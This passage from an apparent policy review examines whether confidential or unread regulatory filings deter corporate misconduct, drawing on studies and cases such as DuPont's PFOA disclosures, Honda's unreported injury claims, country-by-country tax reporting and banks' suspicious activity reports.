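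The study covers 33 newspaper closures, which affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. Heese and colleagues compared each facility, from three years before the closure to three years after, with facilities in places that had kept their newspapers. One of the closed papers was Denver's Rocky Mountain News, which had exposed fraud at Qwest, a telecoms company, a year before the SEC took action.

Newspapers often close because the local economy is failing, and struggling factories may cut corners for the same reason. The researchers therefore controlled for unemployment and the size of the local workforce. The increase was concentrated in counties with few newspapers, and at larger companies and those that local papers had covered most. A general decline should have affected less prominent companies nearby too. The effect vanished when the researchers assigned the closures random dates, though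 this check does not rule out a local slump that began in the same year as the closure.

The most persuasive check used Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took much of newspapers' income. Its arrival in an area made newspaper closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law. Violations and penalties also rose after the closures that Heese and colleagues could link to Craigslist.

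The exact size of the rise in penalties is less certain. Most facilities pay nothing in most years, so the researchers added one dollar to every total before taking logarithms. The resulting percentage depends partly on the amount added. They report that their results hold with a method that avoids this problem.

Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that regulators caught. If reporters had been helping regulators find violations, the true increase would be larger than the measured one. If regulators instead looked harder after a newspaper closed, the measured increase could reflect more enforcement rather than more misconduct. Heese and colleagues checked OSHA's inspections and found no significant change. This makes the second explanation less likely for workplace safety, which accounts for 57 percent of the violations in their data but less than 1 percent of the penalties.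 It provides little evidence about the agencies that imposed most of the fines.

Local reporters learn a lot from employees and suppliers, so the study doesn't show that anyone at the closed newspapers had been reading filings. Its result for 862 facilities that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory comes closer to showing this. Their reported releases rose by about 18 percent after a closure. The filing was the same and still public, but fewer journalists were nearby to read it. The facilities may have become more careless. But they report their own figures, and a manager who no longer expects a headline has less reason to choose the estimation method with the lowest result, so some of the rise could reflect more honest reporting.

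### The SEC's letters to companies

When SEC staff review an annual report and find something unclear or doubtful, they send the company a comment letter. For many years outsiders could get these letters only through slow freedom-of-information requests. In 2004 the SEC announced that it would publish them. Companies' duty to file stayed the same, but investors could now see what the SEC had questioned.

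Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019), in *The effect of enforcement transparency*, used information requests to obtain data on the older letters and compared reviews before and after the change. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to a company's earnings announcements, reasoning that investors respond more to figures they find informative. The reaction was about 10 percent stronger in the year after a published review than in the year before. They found no substantial change after reviews that had stayed private. Companies also became less likely to have to correct their accounts later, and relied less on accounting adjustments that leave room for managers' judgement.

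These are improvements in reporting rather than discipline. But they suggest that a regulator's private criticism has little effect even on the accounts, so confidential filings may do little to discipline firms even when officials read them.

The policy applied to every listed company at once, so there was no comparison group whose letters stayed private after 2004. Comparing each company with itself a year earlier removes slow trends, but not the effect of changes in the reviews. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had recently made regular reviews compulsory. Duro and colleagues also found that the letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, while the SEC assigned relatively more supervisors to them. The improvement was greater at companies with committed institutional investors, which suggests pressure from shareholders. Duro and colleagues could not establish whether the SEC had also worked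 harder because outsiders could now judge its letters.

Hutton, Shu and Zheng studied the same change using data from 1997 to 2015 and were more confident that it affected the agency. Hutton says in Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* that their work shows transparency "effectively changes the behavior of regulators".

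## Court and enforcement records: filings as evidence after the harm

Later liability (q in the exposure formula) can take decades to arrive, but it is one of the channels most likely to still discipline firms when nobody reads their filings.

### From an unread filing to a court case

A signed filing records what the firm told the authorities and when, and often who vouched for it. Investigators would otherwise have to reconstruct this from emails and memories. To prove that the statement was false, or that anyone knew it was, they need a second record that contradicts it, such as a laboratory result or an internal memo. Executives who must certify a listed company's reports also find it harder to blame a subordinate. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, those who wilfully certify a report knowing that it breaks the rules face up to 20 years in prison.

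Lying to the federal government is a crime in itself under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, usually with a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and wilfully and that the statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced an official decision. They need not prove that it did, so a lie on a form can be criminal even if no official read the form. The statute also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. It applies only to matters within federal jurisdiction, so a false report to a state agency usually falls under state law.

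Firms can't avoid liability by filing nothing. Many statutes set a penalty for each day a report is late, and the government does not have to prove that the delay harmed anyone.

Investors who lost money can sue too. Whether they must have read the filing depends on the provision they use.

| Provision | What it covers | What the investor must show about reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | False or misleading statements, made knowingly or recklessly, in connection with trading in securities | Reliance, which courts presume if the statement was public and the shares trade in an efficient market |
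| Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Errors and omissions in the registration statement for an issue of securities | Usually nothing |
| Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | False statements in documents filed with the SEC | That the investor knew of the statement and relied on it |

The presumption of reliance under Rule 10b-5 comes from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The Supreme Court reasoned that public information moves the share price, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the information even if they never saw it. Thousands of shareholders can therefore have a claim even if only a few professionals read the filing. Section 11 is stricter, because the company is liable even for an innocent mistake, and its directors generally avoid liability only by showing that they took reasonable care.

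Companies take these distinctions seriously. In its *Form 8-K* (2006) announcing results for 2005, DuPont stated that the earnings release was not "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 and was not part of any registration statement. The release was therefore not subject to Section 18 or Section 11, but it was still subject to Rule 10b-5.

All these threats expire. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that in a fraud case the SEC's five years start when the fraud occurs, not when it is discovered. Investors have at most five years to sue under Rule 10b-5 and three under Section 11. If nobody opens a false filing for six years, the deadline for using it as evidence in a case may have passed.

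### DuPont and the chemical in the water

From 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in the environment, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information indicating that a chemical poses a substantial risk. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (2005), a memorandum on the settlement by Granta Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, describes what DuPont had withheld.

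In 1981 DuPont obtained the first direct human evidence, from pregnant workers and their babies, that PFOA crosses the placenta. From 1987 it knew that tap water in nearby homes exceeded the company's own PFOA guideline of 1 part per billion. It reported neither finding. In 1997, under the plant's waste permit, the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results.

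The EPA learned of this from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people living near the plant. He obtained the documents through discovery, the procedure that makes each side in an American lawsuit hand over relevant records, and sent copies to the agency in March 2001, nearly twenty years after the placenta results. The EPA filed a complaint in 2004 and settled in December 2005.

DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. It equaled 0.5 percent of DuPont's net income that year, which was $2,053 million. The company did not admit liability, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

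In theory the EPA could have asked for much more. At the maximum daily rate, the penalty for not reporting the placenta results alone came to $183.8 million. But a judge could have cut that to $6.1 million by finding that the failure to report had not directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million by allowing penalties only for the five years before the complaint. A judge could also have ruled that the violation took place in 1981 and that the whole claim was too late.

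Private claims cost DuPont far more. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) puts its 2005 settlement with local residents at $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth around $350 million. In 2017 DuPont paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 more lawsuits. These claims were about the pollution rather than the missing reports, but they depended on the same internal documents.

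Shapira and Zingales used those documents to ask whether the threat of liability should have restrained DuPont in 1984, when its managers learned that PFOA had reached local water supplies. The managers considered an incinerator that would have reduced emissions at a total cost of about $19 million, but decided against it and doubled production. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion. Because the payments came so much later, they were worth only about $100 million in 1984, at that year's interest rate of 9.8 percent. The incinerator was therefore the cheaper choice only if DuPont put its chance of getting caught above 19 percent.

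Shapira and Zingales doubt that the managers thought the risk was so high, because the claimants succeeded through a series of unlikely events. Bilott normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's staff had not realised that the other side could obtain their candid emails. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The claimants then spent their settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If four independent events each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening is about 6 percent.

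This argument may understate the risk, because another lawyer or document might also have exposed the company. The 19 percent figure also depends on the unusually high interest rate. At 5 percent, by a rough calculation, the later payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth buying if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 10 percent.

The threat of liability did affect DuPont's conduct, but in the way Arlen and Kraakman's model would predict. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA. In 1991 executives refused to pay for a study of PFOA's health effects, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Executives who received a memo on the subject in 1994 had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

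Earlier enforcement had not made DuPont report either. In 1996 it settled with the EPA over failures under the same section of the Act, and in 1997 it obtained three rat studies that the EPA later said it should have submitted. Nakayama wrote that companies had sent the agency significantly more information about chemical risks since the 2004 complaint, but he gave no figures.

The case eventually helped correct the harm. A 2002 order required DuPont to provide clean water or treatment to neighbours whose supply contained more than 150 parts per billion of PFOA, and in 2006 the EPA lowered the threshold to 0.5 parts per billion. The EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* attributes the agency's drinking-water orders partly to information gathered through the 2005 settlement.

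### Honda and the missing injury claims

Honda's failure to report all death and injury claims was discovered because two of its submissions to the regulator did not match. Since 2003, large carmakers have had to send quarterly "early warning" reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports must list every claim or notice alleging that a defect killed or injured someone. In a set of questions and answers, Honda (2014) acknowledged that it had reported 1,144 such cases between July 2003 and June 2014 and left out 1,729, or 60 percent of the total.

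In its formal reply to the agency, Honda (2014) explained that 431 cases were missing because staff had left a date field blank or its software did not recognise certain codes. The other 1,298 were missing because Honda had decided that documents its own investigators obtained, such as police reports, did not count as notices.

A Honda employee spotted a problem in 2011, but nobody followed it up. That December, Honda gave NHTSA a list of people killed or injured by exploding Takata airbags. In January 2012, NHTSA staff noticed that some of these people were missing from Honda's quarterly reports. Honda agreed to investigate but did not report back until October 2014, when NHTSA opened an inquiry. The agency noticed the gap more than eight years after the failures began, and the penalty came after more than eleven.

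In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda admitted breaking the reporting rules and agreed to pay $35 million for failing to report deaths and injuries and another $35 million for failing to report warranty claims. The first penalty was about $20,000 for each unreported case. Together, the penalties equalled about 1.7 percent of Honda's net income for the year to March 2015, or six days' profit, based on figures in its *Notice of Amendment of the Summary of Consolidated Financial Results* (2015).

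The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) put the legal maximum fine for a series of violations at $35 million. The maximum per violation was $7,000 a day, so if each missing case counted as a separate violation, Honda would have reached the cap in about three days. Further delay would not have increased the fine. Congress raised the cap to $105 million at the end of 2015.

NHTSA did not have to show that Honda meant to hide anything, which Honda denied, or that the missing reports would have revealed a defect sooner. The reports might not have done so, since only eight of the 1,729 cases involved ruptured Takata airbags, according to *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015), and the agency already knew about some of the ruptures. When an airbag killed the driver Ashley Parham in 2009, for example, Honda left her death out of its quarterly report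 but described it to NHTSA in a separate list.

The case is good evidence that a firm can pay heavily for bad paperwork, but poor evidence that complete paperwork would have prevented injuries. NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2016, after Honda had written new procedures, trained its staff and paid for outside audits. These changes all concerned reporting, so they do not show whether Honda repaired dangerous cars any faster.

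### Regulators or private lawsuits

Private claimants won about a hundred times as much from DuPont as the EPA collected in penalties, while Honda paid its $70 million entirely to the government. Economists have compared countries to find out whether private or government enforcement matters more.

In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer asked lawyers in 49 countries how their law treated companies that sell new shares. They scored each country on its disclosure rules, how easily investors could recover damages, and the regulator's formal powers. Stock markets were larger and more active where the law required more disclosure and made private suits easier, but the regulator's powers made little difference.

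In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), Howell Jackson and Mark Roe disagreed with measuring public enforcement by regulators' formal powers, because a regulator with strong powers may have too little money to use them. They measured budgets and staff instead, and found that countries with better-resourced regulators had larger financial markets. In a direct comparison, regulators' resources mattered about as much as disclosure rules and more than private liability rules.

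Both studies support disclosure, but neither measured misconduct. They also can't easily establish cause, because a country with a large stock market can afford a large regulator and has more investors demanding protection. Even so, Jackson and Roe's result gives reason to doubt that a disclosure law can work equally well when the agency is too small to follow up on the disclosures it receives.

### When the filing protects the firm

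A firm can also use its filing as a defence. An investor who read about a risk, or could have, will struggle to claim that the company hid it. Since 1995, American securities law has protected forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

The protection has limits, because a company may mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, found that a software flaw had exposed users' personal data. Investors alleged that it knew about the flaw when it told them that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of their lawsuit to proceed.

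Telling the regulator can sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits by injured customers, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. More than 500 patients claimed that Merck should have warned them that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax could cause thigh bone fractures. Merck replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not have allowed the warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this defence, known as pre-emption, requires a company to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one.

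An unread report cannot meet the second condition, which requires the agency to have considered the question and replied. An incomplete report fails the first condition. Firms therefore benefit from candour under this defence only if officials respond to the reports they receive.

Federal law can also block claims based on the filing itself. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients argued that a consultant had deceived the FDA to get a medical device onto the market. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue under state law for that deception because policing it was the FDA's job. The agency is unlikely to police deception in a submission it never reads.

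DuPont benefited from accepting a 1991 EPA offer of reduced penalties for chemical companies that handed over reports they should already have filed. It later argued that the deal waived any penalty for its silence about the tap water. The judge said she had great difficulty making sense of the documents, and the EPA reduced the possible penalty to about $1 million by limiting its claim to the years before DuPont's 1996 settlement.

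### What confidentiality removes and what it leaves

Making a filing confidential prevents the lawsuits that begin when someone reads it. Shareholders lose the presumption of reliance from *Basic v. Levinson*, because a statement the market never sees can't move the share price. Neighbours can't learn from the filing that a factory may have harmed them.

An exemption from public-records requests does not normally keep a document out of court. Prosecutors can still subpoena the firm's copy, along with the drafts and data behind it. A claimant can demand the same records in discovery, although the judge may order both sides to keep them secret. Only a separate rule, such as the legal privilege some states gave to environmental audits, would keep the records out of court.

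But the claimant must first reach discovery. A judge will let a lawsuit proceed only if it describes a plausible wrong, and in securities-fraud cases the claimant usually gets no documents until the judge decides whether to dismiss the case. Confidentiality therefore protects firms most when the harm is slow or hard to trace. People notice an explosion without reading a filing, but DuPont's neighbours could not taste PFOA or connect it with an illness that appeared years later.

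Shapira and Zingales explain that chemical companies have also long offered claimants higher settlements in return for strict secrecy, which keeps other victims from learning what the first ones discovered. DuPont tried to stop Bilott from sharing his evidence but failed, and people suing 3M over the same chemical later used it.

Discovery can expose things that no filing would contain. Honda said it reviewed millions of pages its supplier Takata had produced in the airbag litigation and found evidence that Takata had manipulated test data. Honda then reported this to NHTSA.

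Whistleblowers can come forward before there is a lawsuit. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and federal law protects employees who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Even a confidential filing can help them, because an employee who knows what the company told the agency can point to the false sentence. Rewards for exposing pollution are less common, and Shapira and Zingales recommend introducing them.

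Enforcement can also make a firm's records public. NHTSA made Honda agree that the public could see its progress reports and outside audits, and barred the company from withholding any part of them as legally privileged or commercially confidential.

### Why enforcement records mislead

Enforcement records understate deterrence because they cover only the cases where it failed. If a rival carmaker read about Honda's penalty and corrected its own reports, or a chemical company installed a filter because it feared a lawsuit like the one DuPont faced, no court or agency would have a record of it.

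Trends in penalties are also hard to interpret. NHTSA imposed more than $126 million in civil penalties in 2014, more than it had collected in its entire history. The total rose because the agency had become tougher, not because carmakers had suddenly become that much worse, and many of the violations were years old.

The records can also overstate deterrence, because they show large penalties but not undetected violations. The EPA's 1991 offer of reduced penalties for late reports gives a rare indication of how many there were. According to Shapira and Zingales, companies responded with about 11,000 late reports, four times as many as the agency had received in the previous fifteen years. If all of them were overdue, companies had been filing only about one in five required reports. The true share was probably higher, since the reduced penalties gave companies a reason to submit doubtful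 cases too.

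## Statistical studies of reports that stay confidential

Researchers can detect deterrence that court records miss by statistically comparing firms that must file confidential reports with similar firms that need not. The largest group of these studies concerns the taxes of multinational companies.

### Two kinds of tax report

A multinational can cut its tax bill by moving profits on paper to low-tax countries. Its German subsidiary might pay a Cayman Islands subsidiary an inflated fee to use a trademark. To help tax officials spot this, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed the country-by-country report. Since 2016, groups with annual revenue above €750 million have had to file one every year, listing their revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country where they operate. The parent company usually files it with its own tax authority, which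 forwards it in confidence to the authorities of other participating countries where the group is active.

A 2013 European Union directive requires banks and large investment firms with at least one foreign subsidiary to publish their activities, profits and tax payments by country. These public reports first appeared on a large scale in 2015 and are less detailed than the confidential ones.

Tax officials use the confidential reports. Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2024), in *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?*, quote the American tax authority's rules. Under these rules, a report can help officials identify risky groups and open further inquiries, but it can't by itself justify changing a tax bill. Because officials use the reports but the public can't see them, the reports are a test of what enforcement can do without publicity.

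### Confidential reports and tax rates

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared EU groups above and below the €750 million threshold, before the rule (2010 to 2015) and after it (2016 to 2018). She also compared groups just above and just below the threshold. The rule raised her main outcome, the effective tax rate (tax expense as a share of pre-tax profit in a group's accounts), by 1 to 2 percentage points. Hugger (2019), in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, found an increase of about one percentage point.

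A group's effective tax rate can rise without the group paying more tax. If it pays €20 million on a profit of €100 million, its rate is 20 percent. If its profit then falls to €95 million and it pays the same tax, its rate rises to about 21 percent. According to Doeleman and colleagues, Hugger found no increase in groups' total tax payments. Joshi found no significant change over the three years in the profits that groups reported in low-tax countries, although there were signs of less profit shifting from 2018.

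In later work, Hugger found that some groups kept their reported revenue just below €750 million to avoid filing. Groups on either side of the threshold may differ in how much they have to hide, which weakens comparisons between them. The finding also shows that some managers would forgo or delay profits to avoid a report that only tax officials would see, though they may have wanted to avoid the paperwork as much as the scrutiny.

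Joshi suggested that groups might fear a leak as well as an audit. In 2014, journalists obtained confidential rulings that Luxembourg's tax authority gave to companies, and the publicity was embarrassing. But her further tests suggested that enforcement was the main channel.

Doeleman and colleagues think the effects look small partly because multinational groups rearranged their profit shifting. In their model, a report that shows large profits in a tax haven leads to tougher audits everywhere else, so a group wants to save as much tax as possible for each euro it books there. It then shifts less profit from countries with low taxes and may shift more from countries with high taxes.

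Suppose that the tax rate is 30 percent in Germany, 15 percent in Poland and zero in the haven. In the model, with invented figures for the cost of planning and audits, the German subsidiary shifts €60 million to the haven before reporting begins, and the Polish subsidiary shifts €30 million. Afterwards, the German subsidiary shifts €88 million, but €62 million of that goes to Poland, where it attracts less attention, and only €26 million reaches the haven. The group avoids less tax overall, but Germany loses more revenue than before.

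The accounts of 50,128 subsidiaries fit this pattern. After the rule took effect, subsidiaries in low-tax countries became more profitable and those in high-tax countries became less profitable. Doeleman and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by De Simone and Olbert, which found that groups closed subsidiaries in tax havens. Confidential reporting disciplined these groups, but mostly where officials were most likely to look.

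Confidential reporting seems to have achieved less in the United States. Nessa and colleagues (2024) used confidential tax records and the $850 million reporting threshold, and found no evidence that reporting led American groups to shift less income. The American tax authority already received much of the relevant information on another form, so the reports probably added little to its enforcement. The United States also shares the reports only with governments that have signed a separate agreement with it, so these groups had less reason to expect new scrutiny abroad.

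### Banks that had to publish

Overesch and Wolff (2019) studied the public rule by comparing multinational banks with banks it did not affect. The multinational banks' tax expense rose relative to the others', and rose more at those with significant activities in tax havens. Miller (2018), in *New Report Finds Tax Transparency Is Not Just Ethical*, reports that in an earlier version the increase for banks active in European havens was 3.7 percentage points compared with domestic banks. According to Doeleman and colleagues, in the version published in 2021 only banks that had to report haven activities showed an increase.

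Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020), in *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, found no robust increase in the affected banks' effective tax rates overall, and only limited evidence that they shifted less income. Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane (2025), however, found that the banks reduced their subsidiaries in tax havens by about a third relative to multinational insurers.

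We can't attribute the difference between an increase of 3.7 points and one of 1 or 2 points to publicity. The larger figure covers only banks with haven activities, while Joshi's covers groups above the threshold in general. The banks also had to publish before the confidential reports existed, so publication gave new information to tax officials as well as the public. Overesch and Wolff listed this as one possible cause, along with damage to the banks' reputations and the expectation of stricter rules. After the financial crisis, banks also attracted unusual attention from officials and campaigners, unlike most manufacturers.

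### The same reports made public

A later reform comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In June 2021, EU negotiators unexpectedly agreed to make groups with revenue above €750 million publish much of what they already reported to tax authorities, with most starting in 2026. Officials would learn nothing new from the published reports, and the groups had already collected the figures.

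Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024), in *How do investors value the publication of tax information?*, found that the shares of 687 affected companies fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 percent relative to the market within three days, a total loss of €47 billion to €64 billion. Companies more exposed to public scrutiny lost more, which would make sense if investors expected these companies to avoid less tax. But highly profitable companies and those that had previously published little about their business by region also lost more. Investors seem to have worried about helping competitors too, so the loss does not measure expected tax payments. Dutt, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Increasing tax transparency*, found no significant reaction in banks' share prices when the EU agreed on the earlier rule for banks.

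In *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, Soffe and Incerti (2026) tested whether companies changed their taxes before they had to publish anything. They compared listed European companies above the threshold with smaller ones from 2019 to 2023 and found no effect on average. In energy and utilities and in real estate, where newspapers had reported many scandals, effective tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The increases were concentrated among companies with a published score for environmental and social conduct, which Soffe and Incerti treated as a sign that a company was sensitive about its reputation.

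This result is suggestive but calls for caution, because the effect appeared in two industries after the study found none overall. Governments also agreed on a global minimum corporate tax in 2021, and the EU applied it to groups above the same threshold. Soffe and Incerti argue that the minimum tax should not affect companies differently according to their reputation. Energy companies also had to pay windfall taxes that several European governments imposed in 2022 and 2023.

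The results for banks don't have the first of these problems. The new publication rule exempted EU banks because they already had their own, but the minimum tax did not exempt them. Large banks' effective tax rates fell by more than 7 percentage points relative to smaller banks' after 2021. Soffe and Incerti think the banks took advantage of campaigners' growing interest in other industries. The website where Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, once tracked European banks' taxes now leads to a gaming platform. The banks still had to publish their reports, so if the lack of attention explains the fall, a public filing can lose much of its effect when people stop reading it.

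Companies also have more reason to leave things out of a public report. Romania introduced the EU rule early, and Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026), in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, examined the 164 reports companies had published there. They estimated that the rule covered 569 non-EU groups, but only 20 percent of these had published a report, and 38 percent of the reports were incomplete. Apple and Nestlé gave figures only for Romania. In 35 cases, the local subsidiary explained that its parent had not provided the group's data, and in 21 reports, companies invoked a clause that lets them delay publishing commercially sensitive figures.

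Groups of this size generally have to give tax authorities a full breakdown in confidence. The contrast fits Kaplow and Shavell's logic that a firm is more candid when candour does it less harm. But Romania has no specific penalty for failing to publish, and EU law can't force a foreign parent to hand over its data, so weak enforcement may explain the gaps just as well as publicity does.

### Plans that stay in the factory

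Tax officials have good reason to read the reports they receive, so the best evidence on whether a document can change conduct when hardly anyone outside the firm reads it comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that made factories review how they used these chemicals and plan how to use or release less. Under the Massachusetts law, for instance, a factory keeps its plan on site, sends the state only a summary, and does not have to carry the plan out. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), treat such laws as a distinct kind of regulation, in which the state requires firms to plan but leaves the goals and methods to them.

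Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in these states with those elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants across the country already had to publish their releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, so the main change in the 14 states was the duty to plan, although some of the laws also required extra reporting.

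Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more than the others. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process, than to treat the waste afterwards. The additional fall was roughly 30 percent, but it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. One would expect this if planning led staff to find cheap improvements they had overlooked, such as repairing a leaking valve, since they would have fewer left to find in later plans.

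Plants report their own releases, and they drop out of the inventory when they fall below its reporting threshold. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind the study, Stavins and Miller (2004) write that ignoring this could put a Massachusetts plant in the wrong quarter of a ranking by releases 45 percent of the time. If planning helped plants get below the threshold, part of the measured improvement would not be real.

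States that cared enough about pollution to require plans may also have done other things to reduce it. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied state programmes that offered factories technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or charged filing fees and fined those that did not report. Using data on nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003, they found that the programmes reduced average releases by 11 to 15 percent. Some of the improvement that Bennear attributed to planning could therefore have come from these programmes. But Bui and Kapon also found that useful information spread to factories in the same industry in other states. If lessons from the plans spread in the same way, the comparison group would have improved too, and Bennear would have underestimated the effect of planning.

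Their more detailed results help separate the effects of learning from those of fear of punishment. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that no stricter rule already covered, which suggests that factories had not yet worked out how to reduce those releases. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a penalty for not reporting has little effect where officials cannot check.

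Bennear's study is the best available evidence that a document can change conduct through its effects inside the firm. But the laws it examined required more than most disclosure laws do, because staff had to look for ways to reduce pollution as well as measure it. Mine operators and water suppliers had recorded their violations for years and still had plenty of room to improve. A firm may therefore learn much less from having to report a number than from having to find out how to improve it.

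### A year to avoid publication

A regulator can also keep criticism confidential on condition that the firm acts on it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in America. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls, such as how the firm trains and supervises its staff, stay confidential unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months.

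The board carried out this threat even against Deloitte, one of the largest firms, in October 2011, when it published criticisms from a report it had issued in May 2008. Albert Nagy, in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014), found that audit firms lost market share after the board published such criticisms. That gives other firms a reason to act within the year, though some clients may have left because of the firms' poor work rather than because of the published criticisms.

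It is harder to tell whether the threat improves audits, because every inspected firm faces it and there is no comparison group. Firms that satisfy the board may also have written better procedures without doing better work. The arrangement still has an advantage over the SEC's comment letters before 2004, which stayed private whatever the company did. But it takes a lot of officials' attention, because the board has to inspect each firm and then judge whether it has fixed the problems.

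Confidential reports therefore affect firms most clearly through enforcement, at least where officials read the reports and learn something from them. They can also change what happens inside the firm for some years if the law makes staff look for improvements. Outside readers matter only because a report might leak or be published later. None of these studies can isolate the effect of fear of later liability, and none follows a report that an agency receives but never opens.

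## Case histories of confidential reports that agencies did not use

Auditors, journalists and agency staff have sometimes documented what agencies did with the reports they received. Four American cases come closest to showing whether a filing restrains firms when officials make little use of it. The law kept banks' reports on suspicious customers and tobacco companies' ingredient lists confidential. Chemical companies' risk notices were public until the agency stopped posting them, and carmakers' safety data are partly public.

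### Banks' reports on suspicious customers

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report if a transaction of at least $5,000 looks like the proceeds of crime, an attempt to evade reporting rules, or a deal with no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file after noticing the facts, and it may not tell the customer. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which are required even when nothing looks suspicious.

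Staff at 464 law-enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search the database of these reports. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reported that more than 85 percent of federal law-enforcement agencies had direct access, but only 1 percent of local ones did.

Nobody knows how many suspicious activity reports officials have read. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks by their trade association, found that a median of 4 percent of the reports the banks filed in 2017 led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, though only some of the banks kept such records. Officials may have read a larger share, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank.

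The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, instead surveyed investigators, using a representative sample of more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports that over 72 percent of personnel had used banks' reports, including those on cash, between 2015 and 2018. This is compatible with the banks' figure, because most investigators can use the database even if most of the reports in it are never opened. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) gives a direct count for cash reports, finding that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

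GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely don't record how they use suspicious activity reports, so better figures on their use are hard to get. FinCEN surveys its users, and 91 percent of those who replied in fiscal 2025 considered the data valuable. But only about 1,400 replied, and GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of 2 to 10 percent in earlier years.

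According to the tax authority's criminal investigators, 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing, and 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report. But banks had filed at least one report connected with the main suspect in 88.6 percent of new investigations, so investigators mostly search the reports once they already have a suspect.

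Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, used figures from earlier years to estimate that the tax authority opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025. On that basis, about 275 of them (2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893) began with suspicious activity reports, or one investigation for every 17,500 reports filed, although other agencies start investigations too. Anthony, who wants Congress to repeal the law, argues that if the reports help only after the police have a suspect, the police could get the same information with a warrant. But they would have to know which bank to approach, and a bank with no duty to look for odd payments might not have recorded why one seemed odd.

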